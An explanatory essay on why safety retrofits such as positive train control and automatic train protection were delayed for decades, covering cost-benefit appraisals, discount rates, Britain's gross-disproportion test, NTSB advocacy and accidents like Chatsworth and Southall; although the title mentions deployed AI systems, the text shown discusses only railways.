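# Cost arguments and the delay of safety retrofits, from railways to deployed AI systems

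## What a safety retrofit is and who decides on it

A safety retrofit is a safety measure added to a system already in service rather than built into a new one. Retrofits often arrive decades after someone first recommends them. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked the government to study automatic train control because two trains had collided at Darien, Connecticut, the year before. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2020), which regulates railroad safety, announced that such equipment was working on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated, from Darien to a 2019 crash in Ohio, that the equipment could have prevented.

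Railroads and regulators usually gave cost as the reason for the delay. People who have studied the delay disagree about whether cost was a good reason, and some doubt that it was the real one.

### What train protection does

Train protection guards against mistakes by drivers, who on rare occasions pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. Railways learned much earlier to guard against signallers' mistakes with interlocking, a linkage between signals and track switches that stops a signaller from setting up conflicting routes. Drivers' mistakes were harder to guard against, although devices that brake a train when its driver fails to respond to a signal date from the early 1900s. Evans (2013) reports in *The economics of railway safety* that electronics became good enough for automatic train protection (ATP) only in the late 1980s. ATP supervises a train continuously and brakes it if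 it is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead.

American law defines positive train control (PTC) by what it must achieve and leaves the technology open. A PTC system has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into zones where crews are working, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which signals and sensors along the track communicate the train's location, the speed limits and how far the train may go, and equipment on the locomotive slows or stops the train if the driver exceeds either limit. PTC does not address trespassing or collisions with cars on level crossings, which together accounted for about 95% of American rail deaths in the decade to February 2016.

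Britain chose a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), and fitted it in 2002 and 2003. TPWS brakes a train that approaches a selected signal or speed check too fast, but it does not supervise the train between those points.

### Why adding a measure costs more than building it in

Adding a safety device to trains already in service costs more than including it in a new train, because the operator has to modify every existing train as well as pay for the device. Automatic train protection (ATP) also requires work on every stretch of track. Evans gives this as the main reason ATP is so expensive to add to existing signalling. The units already in use are called the installed base, and its size largely determines the cost of a retrofit. The work also takes years, and a device may be worth its price on a busy, fast line but not on a quiet one. A railway can therefore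 remain only partly protected for a long time, with preventable accidents still happening where the device is missing.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, tells its inspectors to include the cost of a temporary shutdown in the cost of a safety measure, though it expects firms to limit that cost by doing the work during planned maintenance. Inspectors also consider the danger of the installation work and whether the old plant will run long enough to justify the expense. HSE accepts that, as a result, an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one of the same kind even after its owner has done everything the law requires.

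Old and new equipment must also work together, and railway equipment often belongs to different companies. American passenger trains commonly run on track that freight railroads own. Under the PTC mandate, a locomotive has to communicate with the system of whichever railroad's main line it is on, including while it crosses at speed from one company's property to another's. The mandate covered 41 railroads, and nearly 100 companies had to coordinate as owners or users of the track. A company that installed the equipment before the others would have paid the full cost of its own installation but gotten only part of the protection. In reply to an NTSB recommendation in 1998, the FRA had already said that passenger railroads could not make their shared lines much safer unless the freight railroads invested too.

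Much of this expense can be avoided if somebody thinks of the measure early enough. A 2025 review by the British rail regulator, summarised in Global Railway Review's *ORR publishes 10 recommendations to improve health and safety interventions across UK*, concluded that better collaboration on the design of rail vehicles could prevent costly corrections later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980 why acting early is difficult. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control "has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out the theory behind this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". He expected this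 cost to be high where a technology comes in large units, takes long to build, ties up a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He advised preferring technologies for which a mistaken decision would be cheap to reverse. Critics have objected that he separated technology too sharply from the society that shapes it.

Railways fit the second half of the dilemma much better than the first. They have nearly every feature on Collingridge's list, but the danger of train collisions was known before the one at Darien. Congress had ordered a study of automatic train control in 1906. An adequate remedy came late, when the installed base was already enormous.

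### The four deciders

The **operator** owns or runs the equipment and can improve it without waiting for an order. It weighs cost as any business does, but regulation can make an improvement commercially worthwhile. For example, since 1947 American passenger trains have needed cab signals or some form of automatic control to run at 80 miles an hour or more, so a railroad that wanted faster trains had a reason to install them. In Britain the operator also has a legal duty to reduce risk, and cost is part of the definition of that duty.

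A **regulator** can compel a retrofit. The FRA writes binding rules for American railroads. In Britain, HSE and its railway counterpart, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), judge whether operators have met their duties, and the courts make the final decision. Regulators normally have to justify what they demand. The FRA evaluates costs and benefits as part of its rulemaking, and British policy is that new safety regulations should require only what is reasonably practicable, unless an international obligation sets another standard.

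The NTSB is an **investigator**. It establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes to the FRA or directly to a company, but it cannot order anyone to make them. It also does not have to show that a recommendation is worth the money. Its reasoning tends to follow what Evans calls the traditional argument in rail and aviation, that if a risk is known and a measure exists that would remove it, somebody should adopt the measure, whatever the size of the risk or the price of the measure. The NTSB relies instead on persistence and publicity. Automatic train control was on its first "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements in 1990, and PTC was still on the list thirty years later.

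Under this division of labour, the NTSB can be right about the cause of an accident and the FRA can be right that the remedy fails its cost test, so no action is taken.

Only the **legislature** can order a retrofit without weighing its cost. Congress did this for positive train control (PTC) in October 2008, about a month after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The Federal Railroad Administration later wrote, in a passage that Evans quotes, that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC". Parliament did something similar for Britain's Train Protection and Warning System. Specific regulations required the system, so no one had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable. Legislatures can also fund a retrofit and change its deadline. US federal grants and loans for PTC came to about $3.4 billion, and Congress moved the deadline from 2015 to 2018, with up to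 two more years for railroads that qualified.

### How officials put cost and safety on one scale

A cost-benefit analysis expresses everything in money, including deaths. Official analyses assign a sum to preventing one death, called the value of preventing a fatality or, by US agencies, the value of a statistical life. Researchers usually derive it from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, so it is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. The official British figure in 2009 was £1.59 million. It is the same for rail and road, partly because surveys found that people valued preventing deaths on each equally, even in the aftermath of the serious 1999 rail collision at Ladbroke Grove in London.

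Suppose, to take an invented case, that a railway has 100 trains and could fit each with a braking device for £50,000. The bill is £5 million, due now. Analysts expect the device to prevent one death every five years over the twenty years that the trains have left, four deaths in all. At £2 million each, the benefits come to £8 million. Benefits divided by costs give the benefit-cost ratio, here 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the measure is worth more than it costs, and below 1 that it is worth less. (A real analysis would add the wreckage and disruption avoided.)

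The costs fall today, however, while the benefits are spread over twenty years. Analysts therefore discount future sums, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting, because money in hand can be used in the meantime. At 8% a year, preventing a death twenty years from now counts for about £430,000 instead of £2 million. The total benefit shrinks to £3.9 million, and the ratio falls to 0.79. At 3%, the total is just under £6 million and the ratio is 1.19. So an analyst using 8% would reject the device and one using 3% would approve it, even though it prevents the same deaths. Both rates are realistic. Among the rail appraisals that Evans compares, the one for British ATP in 1994 used 8% and the one for American PTC used 3%.

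The ratio also depends on how long the trains will remain in service. With only ten years left, even the 3% analysis would give a ratio of about 0.68. A retrofit usually costs more per unit than the same device in a new design and has fewer years of use, so a device that passes a cost-benefit test in a new train may fail it in an old one.

### The "reasonably practicable" test

British law can require a safety measure even when its costs exceed its benefits. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the death of a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every underground roadway secure. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the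 breach. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and is excused only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which binds railway operators today, also uses the phrase "reasonably practicable".

Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, this test starts with a presumption in favour of the safety measure. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable") explains that a firm must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE gives no formula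 for cases in between, but the greater the risk, the more a firm may have to spend relative to the benefit. In the invented example, an analyst using the 8% rate would reject the braking device, but under *Edwards* the railway would probably have to fit it, because the £5 million cost is not grossly more than the £3.9 million benefit.

An operator's ability to pay is irrelevant to the test, and so is the number of similar pieces of equipment it owns. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain’s railways have been reduced SFAIRP* ("so far as is reasonably practicable", 2022) tells inspectors to compare cost and risk for each piece individually. HSE accepts, however, that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, though a partial upgrade might be.

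Evans thinks the original reason for the test no longer holds. In 1949 there was no official value for preventing a death, and the only figure before the court was the compensation paid to the miner's widow, £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. Requiring costs to be grossly higher than benefits before a measure could be rejected made sense when the benefits were so undervalued. The official value is now about 60 times greater, but the wording of the test has not changed, so the law appears to require measures whose benefit-cost ratio is well below 1. ORR answers that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

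A judge shared this doubt in a later case, *Baker v Quantum*, calling gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a law firm's commentary. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

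### Three explanations of delay

One explanation of the fifty-year delay between Darien and 2020 is that it was justified, because the equipment cost far more than its benefits were worth and the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. A second is that the railroads and the FRA failed, because they knew what was killing people and how to stop it but let an argument about cost delay the work. The third is that unfinished technology and the need for many companies to agree on one system were bigger obstacles than cost, and would have delayed the work even if the money had been available.

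## The case that the delay was justified

In March 1995 the British government decided not to fit automatic train protection (ATP) across the national railway. British Rail, the state-owned operator, had tried the equipment on two routes, and it worked, but ministers thought it cost far too much for the number of deaths it would prevent.

### British Rail's pilots and the 1995 decision

The pressure for automatic train protection (ATP) grew out of a crash that ATP could not have prevented. In December 1988, a collision near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Faulty wiring had stopped a signal from turning red, so no driver had passed a red signal. Sir Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, nevertheless included ATP as recommendation 46, The Independent reported. According to the rail regulator's *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a fatal crash at Purley in March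 1989 also helped turn the attention of government and industry to trains that pass red signals.

British Rail promised to put ATP on "a large percentage of the railway". In November 1989 the transport secretary agreed that inspectors should check its progress every six months, according to Hansard (1990). By the time Parliament passed the law privatising the railways in 1993, The Independent was reporting that the promise had led to no more than £10 million of pilot schemes. John Prescott, who had led the opposition to the law, called ATP the first casualty of a conflict between commercial priorities and safety.

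The pilots ran on the Chiltern and Great Western lines. Ministers had British Rail's report on them by June 1994, and Hansard (1994) shows that they sought advice from the Health and Safety Commission (HSC), which oversaw HSE, and from Railtrack, which had taken over the track. British Rail estimated the net cash cost of fitting the whole network at about £759 million over twenty years, a figure a minister later gave in Hansard (1996).

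The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, announced the decision in a written answer in Hansard (1995). Accidents of the kind ATP prevents caused about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail and Railtrack had advised him that the costs of fitting the whole network "far outweigh the benefits". HSC agreed, and added that other safety investments would probably save more lives and give better value. Evans (1996), in *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain*, accepted that ATP would certainly save lives but reached the same conclusion about its cost.

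Mawhinney argued that ATP was not worth its cost, whoever paid. The regulator's history of signalling instead attributes the rejection to affordability. This is a different objection, because a government short of money may turn down a measure that is well worth its cost.

He still proposed to reduce the risk. British Rail and Railtrack were working on a device to remind a driver stopped at a red signal not to start again, which might deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. They were also studying a way to brake trains that approached a red signal too fast. ATP would become standard on new high-speed lines, and Railtrack would consider it whenever it replaced the signalling on a major route. Ministers therefore accepted ATP in new construction but rejected it as a retrofit. By 1997 the braking project had become the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). At that stage, Railtrack planned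 to begin installing it by early 1998 at the places with the greatest risk, provided that the system proved reasonably practicable (Hansard, 1997).

### Three appraisals side by side

Evans later set the figures for ATP beside those for TPWS and for American positive train control (PTC). All three appraisals cover twenty years.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1994 | 2002 | 2009 (probably) |
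| Discount rate | 8% | none | 3% |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6m |
| Costs | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Benefit from deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Benefit from damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Total safety benefits | £57m | £99m | $674m |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Installed? | No | Yes | Yes |

The higher figure for TPWS is not comparable with the figure for ATP. Only the ATP figure is discounted, at 8%, which reduces its later costs. Prices also rose between 1994 and 2002, and Evans thinks the 1994 estimate for ATP was too low.

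These results are hard to overturn. A different discount rate can reverse the result for a measure with a ratio near 1, but the ratios here are far lower. The American figures come from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the mandate into effect. At 7% instead of 3%, the FRA's benefits fall to $440 million and its costs to $9.55 billion, and the ratio is still about 0.05. On its most optimistic cost assumptions, at 3%, the ratio rises only to 0.07. The 8% rate did weaken the case for British ATP. But if its £57 million of benefits had been spread evenly over the twenty years, they would have totalled about £116 million before discounting, still less than a sixth of British Rail's £759 million.

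The ratios are low because drivers pass very few of the many red signals they see, so even a device that works perfectly has few deaths to prevent. The FRA expected PTC to reduce the cost of accidents by about $65 million a year, according to *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney 2016), a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. Preventing deaths made up about 40% of the FRA's total benefits, which at $6 million per death is roughly four deaths a year.

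### The value of a life at which each system breaks even

An obvious objection is that either figure, $6 million or £784,000, is too little for a life. For ATP's benefits to match its cost, the value of preventing a fatality would have to rise from £784,000 to about £14 million. ATP cost £482 million and saved £32 million in damage, which leaves £450 million to be covered by preventing deaths and injuries. The analysis valued that benefit at £25 million, one-eighteenth of the amount needed.

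| | Official value used | Break-even value | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ATP | £0.784m | about £14m | 18 |
| British TPWS | £1.25m | about £11m | 9 |
| American PTC | $6m | about $165m | 27 |

This method raises the value of preventing injuries in step with the value of preventing deaths. If it raised only the value of preventing deaths, the break-even figure for PTC would be about $286 million.

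British officials sometimes used higher values for rail. In its assessment of TPWS, HSE valued preventing a death at £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices, according to Hansard (2002), and the industry's safety body was using £3.46 million for accidents with several deaths. Applying the £3.46 million to every death and injury in Evans's table raises the ratio for TPWS to 0.37. By 2002 HSE had stopped encouraging the higher figure because research on what people would pay did not support it. Evans reviews three British studies of this kind. The first found that people valued safety on the London Underground 50% more highly than safety on the roads, but later studies using different methods replaced that result. None of the three found that a death should count for more because many people died in the same accident. Even a 50% premium would not have justified the cost of ATP.

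A better objection concerns disasters that have not happened yet. In *Evaluating train protection systems*, which grew out of their work for a public inquiry, Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004) discuss how hard it is to value protection against rare but catastrophic accidents. The FRA's analysts included large accidents, adding several notorious ones that were missing from their database, and such accidents account for 41% of the benefits. But an estimate built on past accidents can miss a worse one, and American railroads carry about 100,000 carloads a year of chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. PTC's benefits would equal its costs only if the missing disasters added the equivalent of about 2,100 expected deaths over twenty years. One chlorine release in a large city might kill that many people, but PTC would then break even only if such a release were almost certain to happen in that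 time without it.

### Why waiting can look right every year

None of this yet explains a delay of decades, because nobody in 1970 or 1995 decided to wait that long. A railroad decides whether to install the equipment this year or next. Installing it this year costs an extra year of interest on the capital and maintenance, and provides an extra year of safety.

The FRA's most likely estimate was $5.5 billion to buy and install PTC and $816 million a year to maintain it. Interest at 3% on $5.5 billion is $165 million a year, while the safety benefits are about $65 million a year once the system is complete. Each year of delay therefore saves a net $100 million before counting maintenance, and more than $900 million with maintenance included. The larger sums that railroads later expected to spend strengthen this result, since interest at 3% on $10 billion is $300 million a year. Railroads also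 pay far more than 3% for capital. The FRA had earlier put the rate at 13.3%, which comes to about $730 million a year on $5.5 billion.

The calculation gives the same answer every year unless traffic grows, the equipment gets cheaper or officials put a higher value on safety, so a sensible person could choose a one-year delay fifty times. On the FRA's figures, each year of delay leads to roughly four deaths, which the calculation already includes at $6 million each.

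Waiting can also make the work cheaper. The Federal Railroad Administration expected unit costs to be particularly high before the 2015 deadline, because suppliers cannot expand quickly. However, railroads had already been testing prototypes for years, with about $40 million of federal support, and what they learned did little to reduce the estimated cost of a national system.

The argument also implies more than its supporters usually claim. If the benefits of PTC are a twentieth of its costs, installing it was not justified in 2008 or in 2020, and will not be until the costs or benefits change a great deal. Anyone who accepts the calculation should therefore think the delay was too short.

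The FRA also estimated that PTC could bring another $14.1 billion in benefits over twenty years at a 3% discount rate, or $6.3 billion at 7%, if it let railroads run trains more efficiently and drew freight off the roads. Adding these to the safety benefits raises the ratio of benefits to costs to about 1.1 at the lower rate and 0.7 at the higher one. The FRA left them out of its main analysis because it was unsure whether railroads would achieve them, or could get them more cheaply in another way. Ellig and Horney add that if PTC is profitable, railroads have a reason to buy it without an order from Congress. The FRA had noticed that several railroads were already developing PTC while telling the agency that it offered them nothing beyond safety.

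### What else the money could have bought

Economists measure the cost of ATP by what else the same money would have achieved. A measure that breaks even only if preventing a death is valued at $165 million uses, for each death it prevents, money that could prevent about 27. A government could achieve this by spending the money on measures that just pass the test at $6 million. Someone who objects to putting a price on life still has to justify not preventing the other 26 deaths.

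Other safety uses for the money were easy to find. In the 2000s, an average of 33 passengers and staff died each year on American railroads from all causes. The average for members of the public who were not trespassing was 362, nearly all of them at level crossings, where positive train control (PTC) does not protect people in cars.

Some economists have wondered whether expensive train protection could increase deaths by raising fares and pushing passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains. Evans and a colleague tested this for a generic system similar to ATP in Britain and found that the effect would be small, so ATP, though poor value, would not have made travel more dangerous.

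The argument from alternatives has two weaknesses. The first is that hardly anybody has shown what the alternatives would achieve. Evans found few published cost-benefit studies of level crossing improvements, although crossings seem an obvious subject for them. In his answer, Mawhinney listed several cheaper ways to reduce the same risk as ATP but did not promise to spend any particular sum on them. The second is that money saved on a retrofit does not necessarily go to other safety work. British Rail belonged to the state, so ministers could in principle have spent its savings that way. American freight railroads are private companies, and a railroad that does not buy PTC can pay the money to its shareholders instead. In that case, the comparison shows that society could have used the money better, but gives no reason to expect that it would have.

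### How large a disproportion the law allows

In Britain, the *Edwards* test of gross disproportion makes it hard to reject a measure merely because its benefit-cost ratio is below 1. Evans adds that the test's vagueness makes railways even more cautious. Nobody knows exactly what the law requires, so managers and their lawyers, who don't want to break it, tend to adopt measures with ratios well below 1.

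This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a measure with a ratio of 0.8. It is a much weaker argument for ATP, whose costs were more than eight times its benefits. HSE applied the legal test and concluded that fitting ATP to the whole network would not be reasonably practicable. The test did not apply to TPWS, whose costs were between five and six times its benefits, because Parliament had ordered it. After two more fatal collisions, a public inquiry proposed a timetable for full train protection as part of a new European signalling system. HSE's *Train Protection*, a specialist review of the economics, advised against that timetable, though it also found many weaknesses in the industry's analysis.

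### What Congress knew in 2008

The FRA told Congress in 1994, and again in later reports, that it could not justify a PTC mandate by the safety benefits. Ellig and Horney looked for evidence that Congress had considered this, and found six hearings between 2005 and 2007 at which the costs or benefits of PTC came up. One FRA witness mentioned the agency's most recent study. The only cost estimate, $5 billion to $8 billion, came from the head of the BNSF railway. The House and Senate committee reports neither mentioned the FRA's findings nor compared PTC with other ways to reduce human error. The final Act contained more than a dozen other safety measures, from training standards to crossing grants, and nobody had worked out which of them would save the most lives for the money. The responsible committees received the FRA's totals for the mandate in GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal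 Railroad Administration* (2010), more than a year after the vote. Ellig and Horney conclude that Congress should have to analyse its own mandates as agencies analyse theirs.

The FRA gave a different account in its 2010 rule, writing that Congress had known that the safety benefits were small in money terms and had set its own value on PTC. The Senate committee's report gives this some support. It put the toll of accidents that PTC could prevent at about 7 deaths and 55 injuries a year, and it said that many railroads thought the benefits did not justify a cost of $6 billion to $8 billion. Over twenty years, that is $43 million to $57 million per death prevented, excluding maintenance and giving no value to the injuries prevented. A senator who read the report could have worked out that the cost per death prevented was far above $6 million.

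Even so, the FRA's reply establishes who was entitled to decide, not whether they decided well. Elected legislators may value things that an analysis leaves out, such as the trust of passengers who can do nothing to protect themselves. But if Congress had valued preventing a death at $165 million, it would have had to spend enormous sums on level crossings too. It seems more likely that members wanted to prevent another Chatsworth and never thought in terms of a value per death. Evans similarly argues that, with TPWS, Parliament implied a higher value for preventing rail casualties, but that nobody has said how widely that value applies.

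The FRA at first used Congress's supposed valuation to defend requiring PTC on a large network. Railroads wanted to leave out lines that would no longer carry passengers or poisonous chemicals by 2015, unless the FRA could show that PTC on them would be worth the cost. The FRA refused and based the network on 2008 traffic. The railroads' association sued, and in 2012 the FRA gave way as part of a settlement. The new rule spared railroads the expense of PTC or substitute measures on about 10,000 miles of track. At a 3% discount rate, it saved them an estimated $818 million and reduced safety benefits by an estimated $27.5 million to $39 million.

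### The Railway Safety Act

The same dispute now extends to newer retrofits. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated, and released toxic chemicals. Senators introduced a Railway Safety Act the following month and a new version in February 2026. *US Senators revive rail safety bill after toxic derailment* (2026) reports that the bill would require detectors for overheated bearings every 15 miles on average instead of every 25, remove an older type of tank car from hazardous service by 2027, and require two-person crews on the largest railroads' freight trains. Senator John Fetterman, one of its sponsors, called the derailment "something we could have prevented". He was making the traditional argument that preventable accidents ought to be prevented, and he gave no figure for cost in that statement.

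Stout (2026) makes the opposing case in *The Wrong Track*, written for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group partly funded by companies. He objects that the Act would require the FRA to issue rules even if its own analysis found that their costs exceeded their benefits, and he cites PTC as a warning. By one estimate he cites, the detector requirement alone would cost $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. He also cites a 2026 study for Minnesota's transport department, in which consultants modelled the ten-year costs and benefits of placing detectors every 10, 15 or 20 miles on the state's smaller railroads. The estimated running costs exceeded the safety benefits at every spacing. Meanwhile, the large railroads had added about 1,000 detectors without a mandate.

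Stout's own break-even calculation is weaker, because it uses the $10 billion cost of PTC instead of an estimate of the Act's cost, and because it counts only property damage. He divides the $10 billion by $122,000, the average property damage in a rail accident. The Act would then have to prevent about 80,000 accidents in ten years, or nearly 4,000 if all of them were severe derailments. But property damage made up only about a quarter of the benefits in the FRA's analysis of PTC. If the proportions were similar here, preventing about 900 severe derailments in ten years would be enough. That is still a lot, since the large railroads have only a few hundred main-line derailments of any severity each year.

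Cost has not divided the parties in the usual way. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add most of the Act to a highway bill, after President Trump urged it to. The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Sam Graves, opposed the amendment because it would cost Americans "billions". The head of the railroads' association complained of higher costs "with no proven safety benefit", according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included in transportation*. The libertarian magazine Reason doubted that evidence had much to do with the result. Its article *The New Transportation Bill Puts Special Interests Above Safety* (2026) pointed out that legislators had softened the tank-car deadlines despite repeated NTSB recommendations, and that the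 fight over inspections was mostly about which workers would do them.

In July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's public works committee, was leaning against attaching the rail measure to a temporary extension of the current highway law, according to Ogozalek and Marquette's *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway* (2026). The House never voted on the full bill. Land Line, in *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), expects another extension, which would leave the decision to the Congress that meets in January 2027, almost four years after the derailment.

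## The case that the delay was a failure

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) never accepted cost as a reason to do without train protection. Congress took the agency out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that investigators could not work properly inside a department whose own decisions might have contributed to an accident. In its *Testimony on Amtrak*, the NTSB told a Senate committee in 2019 that train control could have prevented more than 150 accidents since 1969, in which almost 300 people died. On this view, the expense does not excuse the delay, because the railroads and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) knew how people would die and what would save them.

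### What the NTSB asked for

On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut. One crew should have stopped for a signal and entered a siding to let the other train pass. The NTSB lists four dead and 43 injured, while *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, a short history from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists two dead and 45 injured.

The recommendation that followed, R-70-20, was weaker than later accounts suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NTSB asked the FRA to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains have to meet other trains. The recommendation did not cover speeding, work crews or freight-only lines, and the FRA could have satisfied it by writing a report, without requiring anyone to install anything. Yet the Belfer Center dates the NTSB's advocacy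 of positive train control (PTC) from 1970, and in 2021 the NTSB said that it had been calling for PTC for more than fifty years.

Later requests were firmer. In 1987 the NTSB called for positive train separation, meaning equipment that keeps trains apart even when a crew makes a mistake, and in 1990 it put train control on its first Most Wanted List. In February 1996 a Maryland commuter train collided with an Amtrak train near Silver Spring, killing three crew members and eight passengers on the commuter train. In August 1997 the NTSB asked the FRA to require positive train separation on all tracks where commuter and intercity passenger railroads operate. It also recommended that CSX, which owned the track at Silver Spring, install it.

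The FRA replied in 1998 that signal-based technology was expensive. The answer, it wrote, was "more affordable technology" and joint commitments by freight and passenger railroads. It also warned against burdening passenger railroads so heavily that they cut services and sent their customers to less safe forms of transport. In 2004 the FRA told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits but that it expected PTC to become more affordable. It was waiting for a price that depended partly on its own decision, since suppliers have little reason to develop a cheaper system for customers who may never have to buy one. (It did help to pay for prototypes.)

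The length of the delay depends on which NTSB request it is counted from. The usual figure of fifty years starts in 1970, when the NTSB asked only for a study and nobody could have bought PTC. In 1997 the NTSB asked for a requirement on every passenger line. The congressional mandate came eleven years after that request and a working system twenty-three years after it, which is still a long time but less than half the usual figure.

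The FRA is more open to criticism for doing so little with older devices. In 1922 its predecessor, the Interstate Commerce Commission, ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train stop or train control on about 5,000 miles of track. By 1947, when the commission set its 80-mile-an-hour threshold for passenger trains, such devices covered more than 14,100 miles. The FRA reviewed the threshold in 1984 and found no compelling argument for raising or lowering it. A railroad whose passenger trains ran at 79 miles an hour could therefore keep relying on the driver alone.

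### Graniteville and Chatsworth

Two accidents did the most to change the law. The first happened in January 2005 at Graniteville, South Carolina, on a line without signals, which railroads call dark territory. About 40% of the North American network is dark territory, where crews depend on a dispatcher's instructions. Somebody had left a hand-operated switch in the wrong position, and it diverted a freight train carrying chlorine onto a side track, where it hit a parked train. One derailed car released its gas. Nine people died, eight of them members of the public, and 5,400 people living within a mile had to leave their homes for two weeks. The accident helped produce the 2007 bills that would have required PTC in some circumstances.

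On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train and a Union Pacific freight train were approaching each other on a single track at Chatsworth, California. The dispatcher set the switches to send the freight train into a siding while the commuter train waited. This turned the commuter train's signal red and the signals before it yellow. Metrolink's rules required the engineer to call out each restrictive signal by radio and the conductor to repeat it. A recording shows that the engineer called out the first, a flashing yellow, but the conductor did not remember hearing it. Neither called out the second. The engineer was texting and drove past the red signal. The freight crew came out of a tunnel into a curve, saw the other train and braked, but could not stop in time. The collision drove the commuter locomotive back into the first passenger car, killing 25 people and injuring 102.

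The NTSB blamed the engineer's texting and found that the lack of PTC had contributed. The line also had no cab signals, automatic train stop or automatic train control. One reason was the cost of also equipping freight locomotives, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by the Congressional Research Service.

Chatsworth is much stronger evidence of failure than Graniteville. It repeated Darien almost exactly, thirty-nine years later, when a crew that should have waited for another train ran past the signal. It also happened at the kind of place R-70-20 described, so even a rule based on that modest request might have prevented it. At Graniteville, only a system that monitored the switch itself would have helped. The NTSB's requests of 1970 and 1997 both concerned passenger trains, and older train-stop devices depend on signals, which the line did not have.

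The NTSB's total of 154 accidents needs similar care. According to the Belfer Center, they caused 305 deaths and 6,883 injuries and led to 82 recommendations. A complete, working, modern system could have prevented those deaths if every railroad had had one since 1969. But deaths caused by delay can be counted only from the time when railroads could have bought and installed the equipment. The NTSB also counts only accidents it investigated, so its list may leave out some less serious ones.

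The 305 deaths occurred over half a century, about six a year, so a conventional analysis would count preventing them as a small benefit. The FRA and the Senate had already used similar numbers, so the two sides hardly disagree about the facts. To call the delay a failure, the investigators need either a reason to give those deaths more weight than such an analysis does or evidence that nobody used a cheaper measure that was available.

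### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

After British ministers decided in 1995 against fitting automatic train protection (ATP) nationally, there were three serious collisions that it would have prevented. In one of them, near Watford in 1996, a driver failed to respond correctly to two caution signals and reached a red one at 68 miles an hour. The train stopped 222 yards beyond the signal, across a junction, and an empty train ran into it. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that ATP would have prevented the collision.

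The train that crashed at Southall, west London, in 1997 was fitted with ATP, but the equipment was not in use. The train belonged to Great Western, one of the two operators in British Rail's pilot scheme. It also had an older device, the automatic warning system, which sounds a warning as a train approaches a red signal and brakes if the driver does not respond. That was off too, because nobody had repaired a reported fault. The driver passed a red signal, and seven people died. The inquiry found that such faults were occurring on Great Western services almost ten times a week and that trains often ran with the device switched off. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* summarises the inquiry's view that, until the crash, there had been neither the will nor the commitment to bring ATP fully into operation, and that Great Western had come close to abandoning it. After the crash,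 the company got ATP working, though it remained unreliable.

Cost-benefit analysis does not excuse the Southall crash, because the equipment was already paid for and the remaining expense was maintaining it and training people to use it. The crash also shows that buying a safety device does not complete a retrofit. In Spain in 2013, 79 passengers died when a train derailed at excessive speed. Investigators found that the railway had turned off the train control system on some of its locomotives because it was not working properly.

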